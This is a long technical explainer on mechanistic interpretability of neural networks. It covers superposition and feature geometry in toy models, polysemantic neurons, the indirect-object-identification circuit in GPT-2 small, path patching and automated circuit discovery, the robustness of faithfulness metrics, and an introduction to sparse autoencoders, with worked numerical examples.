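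In a larger experiment, 400 equally important features competed for 30 dimensions. To describe how much room each feature got, the team defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. For each of the three spokes this is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, which makes sense because three features share two dimensions. One might expect the values in the trained networks to be spread out, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

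| Shape | Features and dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons, which repel one another, would arrange themselves on a sphere. In large networks, the features formed many such shapes at right angles to each other, so each feature interfered with only a few others.

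The researchers thought some of this was "too elegant to be true" and quite possibly a peculiarity of the toy model. Real features differ in frequency and importance, which distorts the shapes. When the team made one of five features in a pentagon rarer, the pentagon first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution abruptly changed to two pairs of opposite features, and the rare feature was no longer represented.

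The results on related features probably matter more for real neurons. Features that always occurred together usually ended up at right angles, where they don't interfere, and features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. *Zoom In* similarly suggests that dogs and cars can share neurons because they rarely appear in the same place. Different networks may therefore combine the same unrelated features, so finding the same mixture in two networks doesn't show that the mixture is a single concept.

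### One weight and 25 connections

In the three-feature example, the first of the two compressed numbers is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for the other two. The second is about 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. An atlas of this layer would have two entries, both describing mixtures, and no entry that corresponds to a feature. (The compressed layer has no nonlinear function of its own, so its axes are arbitrary. But in related experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can form.)

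Even if an atlas listed every meaning of every neuron, a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each would still cover 25 possible connections between those meanings, according to the explainer *What are polysemantic neurons*.

In a smaller case, suppose that neuron A has a share of 0.5 in the direction for "cat" and 0.5 in the direction for "car", and neuron B in the next layer has a share of 0.5 in "fur" and 0.5 in "wheel". If the weight from A to B is 0.8, it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 to each of four connections: cat to fur, cat to wheel, car to fur and car to wheel. Only cat to fur and car to wheel make sense. Weights between other neurons may strengthen those two and cancel the others, so the true strength of each connection is a sum over all the neurons involved in its two features. The weight from A to B alone doesn't show which connections the network relies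 on. Methods that give a neuron several descriptions, such as that of Liu and colleagues, would make it easier to list the 25 possibilities, but not to choose among them.

Even someone who knew all the directions would have to deal with connections that exist only because the directions overlap. In the three-feature network's matrix WᵀW, every feature appears to inhibit the other two with a strength of −½, but the features are independent, and the network works best when the ReLU removes this inhibition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and describe them as a central obstacle to understanding a whole model's circuits. They say avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how they affect each other and the output.

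### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of superposition often merge three claims: that neurons respond to several unrelated things, that there are more features than dimensions, and that features are linear directions. The first is an observation, and Barez and colleagues list the other two among the field's core hypotheses.

Neurons can have several meanings without superposition. The fruit layer at the start had two neurons, for red and green light. If the features that matter are hue, A − B, and brightness, A + B, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others, in which the network encodes features nonlinearly or represents its inputs compositionally without separate features. Rotating the fruit layer's axes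 would produce a perfect atlas, but no rotation can give every feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions.

The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely one divides concepts. For example, one method split the meaning of the neuron for university towns into three. The number of descriptions is therefore a risky measure of superposition.

### Looking for superposition in language models

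In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each of more than 100 features in ten categories, they trained a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer, a method they called sparse probing. If the classifier works with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature, at least on the test data. If it works only with a larger k, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

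The clearest signs of superposition came from 21 compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. For each term, the researchers found many individual neurons that fired on it but not on pairs sharing only one of its words. In a broader collection of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", among many other things, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations across ten billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so an atlas entry built from those 20 examples would have missed almost everything else it responds to.

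Three neurons in one layer all fired on "social security", but each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers looked at. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 for "social security" and up to 5 for one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. The sum is then 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for the others. This kind of code suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once. In the toy model, too, features that never occur together share space most readily.

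Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that a network would need large input weights and strongly negative constants to detect phrases this way. They found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

This is good evidence that neurons respond to several things and that a few neurons together can identify one thing. It is weaker evidence that features outnumber dimensions, because nobody counted the features. A probe can also need several neurons without superposition. The researchers found neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three such neurons, each with one clear meaning. A probe using one of them would then do poorly and a probe using all three would do well, just as in superposition. Together, the measurements of phrases and weights make superposition the more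 likely explanation for the early layers, but they don't extend to the whole model.

In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning. One fires throughout French text, and another fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected the error on other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the same test raised the error on French text by only 0.2%, so the larger model must have other ways of detecting French text.

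The researchers acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to prove that such a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and any random sample could miss a very rare second meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

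Larger models do not always give each feature its own neuron. As models grew, features needed fewer neurons on average, but the number hardly changed for compound words and parts of speech. Some broad features may also split into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. This complicates one definition that Elhage and colleagues proposed, that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network reliably devotes a neuron to.

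### Whether features are single directions

The toy model can't test the third claim because the claim is built into it. Each input feature contributes its direction multiplied by its strength, and the network has no other way to store the feature. The evidence has to come from trained models. Probes, for example, detect many features using only a weighted sum of activations, but a successful probe for one feature doesn't show that a whole layer is a sum of such directions.

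Word order is a particular problem for the hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that represents a sentence by adding up one direction per word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. Separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" could solve this, but 10,000 words in ten grammatical roles would then need 100,000 unrelated directions, and the model would have to learn each separately.

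The alternative they tested combines one vector for the word, f, with one for its role, r. The representation of the sentence is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. This requires only 10,010 vectors for the same vocabulary. The researchers fitted the formula to the internal representations of seven language models, then replaced the representations with what the formula produced. The models' behaviour changed little. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. And the formula worked for words in roles where it had not seen them during fitting, which a list of unrelated directions would not explain.

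These results are consistent with superposition, since the formula is still a sum. But they suggest that many directions a researcher might list as separate features are combinations of a smaller set of parts. Whether one counts the combinations or the parts changes the estimate of how many features a layer contains, and therefore how crowded it is.

Some features also seem to need more than one dimension. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are an example, if *Structuring Sparsity* is right that the underlying feature is a circle of orientations. A method that looks for single directions would split that circle into several features, making the layer appear to represent more features than it does.

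### Mixed neurons by accident

Superposition explains mixed neurons as the result of a network having too few neurons for its features. Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that they can also arise by accident when there are enough neurons. A network's weights are random before training, so two features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron. Certain training conditions, such as a penalty that encourages sparse activations, then strengthen each feature's strongest connection, and both features stay on that neuron.

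Features often share a neuron by chance, for the same reason that people in a group often share a birthday. If 100 features each pick one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features will share a neuron, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and don't think it rules out superposition.

If neurons mix features by accident, a change to training could separate the features without making the network worse. But if a layer has fewer neurons than features, separating some features will force others to overlap more or drop out.

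### An attempt to repair the neurons

A few months before the toy models, the Anthropic group had tried to get cleaner neurons by changing the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^{xᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{xⱼ}

The fractions add up to a fixed total, and the neurons with the largest values get most of it. If four neurons have input values (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged. If the same signal is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it much more than keeping it on one, which favors aligning features with individual neurons during training.

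To see whether this worked, people judged neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. The share of neurons that seemed to have an understandable meaning rose substantially, to about 60%, and according to *Softmax Linear Units* the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. The 60% figure is limited because people judged the neurons after a quick look, which would also have made the "Schönhe" neuron seem simple.

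The researchers suspected that part of the improvement was an illusion. To keep performance up, they had added a step after SoLU that rescales the activations. They thought features spread over many neurons might survive as small activations, which this step would enlarge again. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes the concern as some features becoming easier to interpret while others that were already hard to interpret become harder. The first group would be aligned with individual neurons, and the second would be spread across many.

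The team took the results as moderate evidence for superposition. If mixed neurons were only an accident, a change that aligned features with neurons should not require a hidden second tier of features to keep the model working. But the team only suspected that this second tier existed, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence for it. Much of the later work on the problem left the neurons unchanged and looked for the features after training, mainly with sparse autoencoders.

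### Later tests of the theory

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) note in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the 2022 experiments covered only networks with an unlimited supply of training examples. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise them instead of learning general features, and the toy results don't show how it would store what it has memorised.

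*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied the same network with equally important features and measured how many of the n features have directions of substantial length. If this number is no larger than m, the directions can all be at right angles. If it is between m and n, the directions have to overlap, and some features are still left out. If it equals n, every feature has a direction. Superposition can therefore be partial, so even a complete list of a layer's directions might omit features in the data.

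Researchers also use the toy model to test other methods, because they know the right answer for it, which they don't for a language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into separate mechanisms. In the toy model, each column of W should be one mechanism, because a column matters only when its feature is active.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares possible basic units in real models on two measures. Faithfulness is how much of the variation in a layer's activations the units can reproduce, and stability is the share of units that remain distinguishable when several are active together.

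| Unit | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Commonly used sparse autoencoder features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Units found with larger autoencoders | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Neurons reproduce the activations perfectly because they are the activations, but almost none of them meet the stability criterion. The last row comes from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and only autoencoders large enough for the amount of data reached those scores. These results support the idea that a layer's activations can be written as sparse sums of many nearly perpendicular directions. However, the evidence is not fully independent of that idea, because Hu and colleagues define good units as sparse and nearly perpendicular, and designed their measure of angles to bring out that structure. Both scores also measure only how well the units describe activations, so a set of directions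 could do well on both without being the parts the model computes with.

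## The circuit of attention heads that picks a name in GPT-2

Superposition makes it hard to describe a circuit in terms of neurons, because a single weight between two neurons may serve several connections at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads instead, which are larger components. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found includes 26 of the 144 heads and became the most studied circuit in any language model.

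The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object, and John is the subject, whose name occurs twice. The researchers generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score (logit) the model gives "Mary" as the next token minus the score it gives "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, but the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce a name at all.

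### Why a list of neurons would not explain the choice

Suppose a perfect atlas of GPT-2 listed some neurons that fire on "Mary", some that fire on "John" and some that fire on any first name. All of them would fire somewhere in this sentence, and all would still fire if the second half read "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The answer depends on which name occurs twice, which is a relation between positions in the text.

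Only attention heads can carry that information to the last word. A neuron at the last word might well fire when the model is about to output "Mary". An atlas could label that neuron correctly without showing how the name got there from the second word of the sentence, or why John's name didn't.

### Patching a head, and patching a path

Activation patching needs a second sentence with the same structure, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This sentence has three different names, so it has no single right answer. Researchers run the model on both sentences, then run it on the first again while replacing one head's output with its output from the second. If the logit difference falls from 3.6 to 2.6, for example, the part of the head's output that depended on the names contributed 1.0 to the original difference.

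This doesn't show how the head had its effect. A head in layer 7 might raise the score of "Mary" directly, or it might change what a head in layer 9 does. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these cases. To test whether head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, counting from zero) affects the query of head 9.9, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
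2. They run it on the Mary sentence with every head frozen at its saved output, except 7.9, which gets its output from the Alice sentence. They record the query that 9.9 would now compute. No other head can pass the change along.
3. They run the Mary sentence once more, give 9.9 the recorded query, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the logit difference measures the path from 7.9 to that query.

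The team started at the output and worked backwards, first finding the heads that affect the scores directly, then the heads that affect those heads. The table lists the heads in the order the model computes them.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
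| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went", which also signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from the first |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
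| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

### How the name movers find Mary

On average, the name movers direct 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into scores for the next token. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. The team speculates that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

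The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because of their queries, which the four S-inhibition heads influence. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be sending information about which name to avoid, its position, or both. To find out, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed only one of these signals.

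| Name signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals, then 2.31p + 0.99t approximates all six logit differences, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. The heads mostly pass along something like a pointer to the position of the name to avoid. A catalogue of the words that activate each component would probably miss this.

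The pointer comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

### Induction heads

Anthropic researchers had described induction heads before the IOI work. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "Durs" and "ley", and later "Durs" appears again. In an early layer, a previous token head records at "ley" that "Durs" came before it. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, and the Anthropic team found it in attention-only models with two layers but not in those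 with one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raise the score of the token it attends to. Random sequences are a good test because the model can't have memorised them.

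Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, this ability improved suddenly at the same time as the heads appeared. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the improvement occurred. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

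Later experiments on somewhat larger models support part of the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance on artificial token sequences. The performance of a model with 3 billion weights fell sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Artificial sequences favour induction, however, so this doesn't show that models rely mainly on these heads in ordinary text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. In that model, the training time before one appears grows with the square of the context length.

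In the IOI circuit, induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", as their definition predicts, but predicting "went" again would not help the model. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign of where "John" occurred earlier. Wang and colleagues did not work out how, and they left out some checks on the weights for lack of time. The name "induction head" describes what these heads do on random tokens, which is not enough to deduce their role in this sentence.

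### Heads that take over after ablation

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, because the circuit seemed to depend on these heads. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had become the main contributors. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it.

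Wang and colleagues picked the eight new heads with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers even when no heads are knocked out. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, and one mainly attends to John and copies that name. They guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

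Backup heads are a problem for ablation in general. A component can contribute most to the intact model's output and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it, because backups take over.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing all the other heads. They used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that the sentence calls for a name but removes the information about which one. They chose this over setting the outputs to zero because later components may rely on a head's typical output. They also specified the positions in the sentence where each head belongs to the circuit, and ablated the head at all other positions.

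The first test, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

This test can't detect missing parts that duplicate others. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them gets a perfect score. The second test, completeness, removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that they still perform alike. If the circuit leaves out a backup mechanism, the full model will do better. The IOI circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, some produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups,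 and it was unclear what the circuit was missing.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, which is a low threshold.

A smaller circuit with 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The negative heads may be the reason, since removing both of them from the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, well above the model's own. A circuit can thus get a good faithfulness score by leaving out helpful and harmful parts whose effects cancel. The smaller circuit did worse than the 26-head one when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

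The circuit analysis also leaves the MLP blocks intact. Removing any single MLP other than the first had little effect, but removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The 26 heads depend on the MLPs, but the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

### Ratios that later work uses

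A logit difference may be above zero even when every part that could belong to a circuit has been ablated. Later studies therefore subtract this baseline. If F(M) is the score of the full model, F(C) the score of the circuit alone, F(M∖C) the score of the model without the circuit, and F(∅) the score with everything ablated,

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

completeness = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

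Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.5 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0/3.5, or about 0.86. If the model without the circuit still reaches 1.2, completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Faithfulness should be close to 1 and completeness close to 0, since a high completeness value means that the rest of the model can do the task too. This version of completeness requires a single ablation, whereas the 2022 version has to hold for every subset of the circuit.

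### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote a program for this part of the work, called ACDC. People still choose the task, the prompts and the altered prompts, and they still have to interpret the circuit afterwards. ACDC treats heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and every route from one to a later one through the residual stream as an edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when each head's queries, keys and values count separately. The search works as follows:

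1. Start with all the edges and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
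5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

With τ = 0.0575, an edge is deleted if removing it raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23, but kept if removing it raises the divergence from 0.23 to 0.40.

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template, and a run took eight minutes. The program found nine heads, including name movers and S-inhibition heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. It missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold it found these too, along with several heads not on that list. It did better on another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found by hand all 68 edges it kept for that task.

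ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of the manual IOI circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.869 with the KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. When it used the KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros, it scored 0.539. The manual circuit is an imperfect standard, since it may include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

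Redundant parts also complicate this kind of search. If either of two mechanisms is enough, deleting the first doesn't hurt performance, so the program removes it. The second then becomes essential and stays. The final circuit is faithful, but the order of the search determines which of the two mechanisms it contains.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position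 in the sentence.

The percentage also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The 2022 figure of 87% comes from averaging first, which hides how much the prompts differ. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

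Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation keeps the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation destroys that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever produces it. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where three automatic methods seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

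This makes 87% a poor number to compare with scores from other studies. It also supports the warning by Joshi and colleagues against concluding more from an intervention than its effect under the conditions tested. It doesn't undermine the evidence for the name movers, which includes their attention patterns and the copying test as well.

### Patching a direction can mislead

Researchers can also patch only one direction in a layer's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a patch can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

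For example, suppose a network turns its input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is always 0. For x = 1 the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first changes the hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried x, although x normally reaches the output through the third number, which the patch leaves unchanged. The patch changes the output by using the difference in the first number to make the second nonzero.

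One check is to drop the part of the direction that later computation ignores. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching it has no effect because the second number is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in GPT-2 on the IOI task and in factual recall. They also presented a successful case in IOI, where researchers already knew from earlier work on the circuit where to look.

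Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find reasonable. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. But in the small example, the patched state never occurs on any input, so the patch shows only that researchers can control the network through that direction. Showing that the network ordinarily relies on it requires separate evidence.

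### Other sentences and other models

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that if the model avoids names that occur twice, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction was specific and correct, though a person might have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to Mary's second mention, which the original account does not cover.

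Automatically found circuits are harder to judge on new wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits with a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. A circuit found on sentences that mention Mary first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences that mention John first. The circuit didn't work even on the sentences used to find it, so these scores don't show a failure to generalise.

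The same behaviour can also depend on different heads in different models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that passes a sufficiency test for IOI. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set had three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads. In each of five models trained from different random seeds, two heads were enough, and only one pair passed.

Different models may still share a mechanism at a more abstract level. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared six models, including larger versions of GPT-2 and models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. In each, changing a limited set of directions reversed the model's choice of name. The researchers then removed small sets of directions at the second mention of the subject, at the last word, or at both. In GPT-2 small, removing those at the second mention was enough to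 reduce the model's accuracy to near chance. The other five models dropped that far only when the researchers removed both sets, so GPT-2 small may depend unusually heavily on one position.

### Benchmarks for circuit methods

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits, and most had been tested in different ways. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares them on four tasks and five models. One track scores how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. The best methods either estimated each part's effect from gradients or learned by optimisation which parts to keep.

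*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how the benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, rather than one, and uses the area under the resulting curve. In that year's competition, entrants improved their scores by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Some of the instability that Miller and colleagues described can therefore be reduced, but a common test still depends on one choice of ablation.

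The other track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions from examples of how the output should change, did best. Geiger helped to develop this method, which is one of those at issue in the dispute over subspace patching. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, although many researchers had hoped they would replace neurons as the basic parts of circuits.

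## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

The analysis of the IOI circuit did not cover the MLP blocks. To describe what happens inside them, researchers needed parts with clearer meanings than neurons. Anthropic had already tried to make the neurons themselves clearer with its SoLU activation function. The group later trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

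*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show why training can favour a neuron with two meanings. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty but gives the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The group stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each have one meaning, and instead looked for features in a trained network's activations.

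### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, most of which are zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when feature i is active, and dᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The list b is a fixed offset, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The directions together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers over many activation vectors to minimise

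L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and training has produced a dictionary with three directions: (0.8, 0.6) for French, (−0.6, 0.8) for legal text and (0, −1) for computer code. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and all the constants are zero. A French contract produces the activations (5, 10). The encoder computes

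- French: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10
- legal text: −0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 5
- code: −10, which the ReLU turns into 0

and the decoder restores the original: 10 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (5, 10). Neither neuron stands for the language or the type of document, but the two active features do.

The table compares this answer with others the autoencoder could give, for λ = 1.

| French, legal, code | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
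|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | (5, 10) | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 13, 9, 5 | (5, 10) | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 10, 0, 0 | (8, 6) | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 9.5, 4.5, 0 | (4.9, 9.3) | 0.5 | 14 | 14.5 |

Without the penalty, the first two answers would be equally good, even though the second reports code in a French contract. The last row has the lowest loss because the penalty favors reporting every feature as slightly weaker than it is, a fault known as shrinkage.

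The loss has no term for what a feature means or how it affects the model's output, so both can be used to test the dictionary.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

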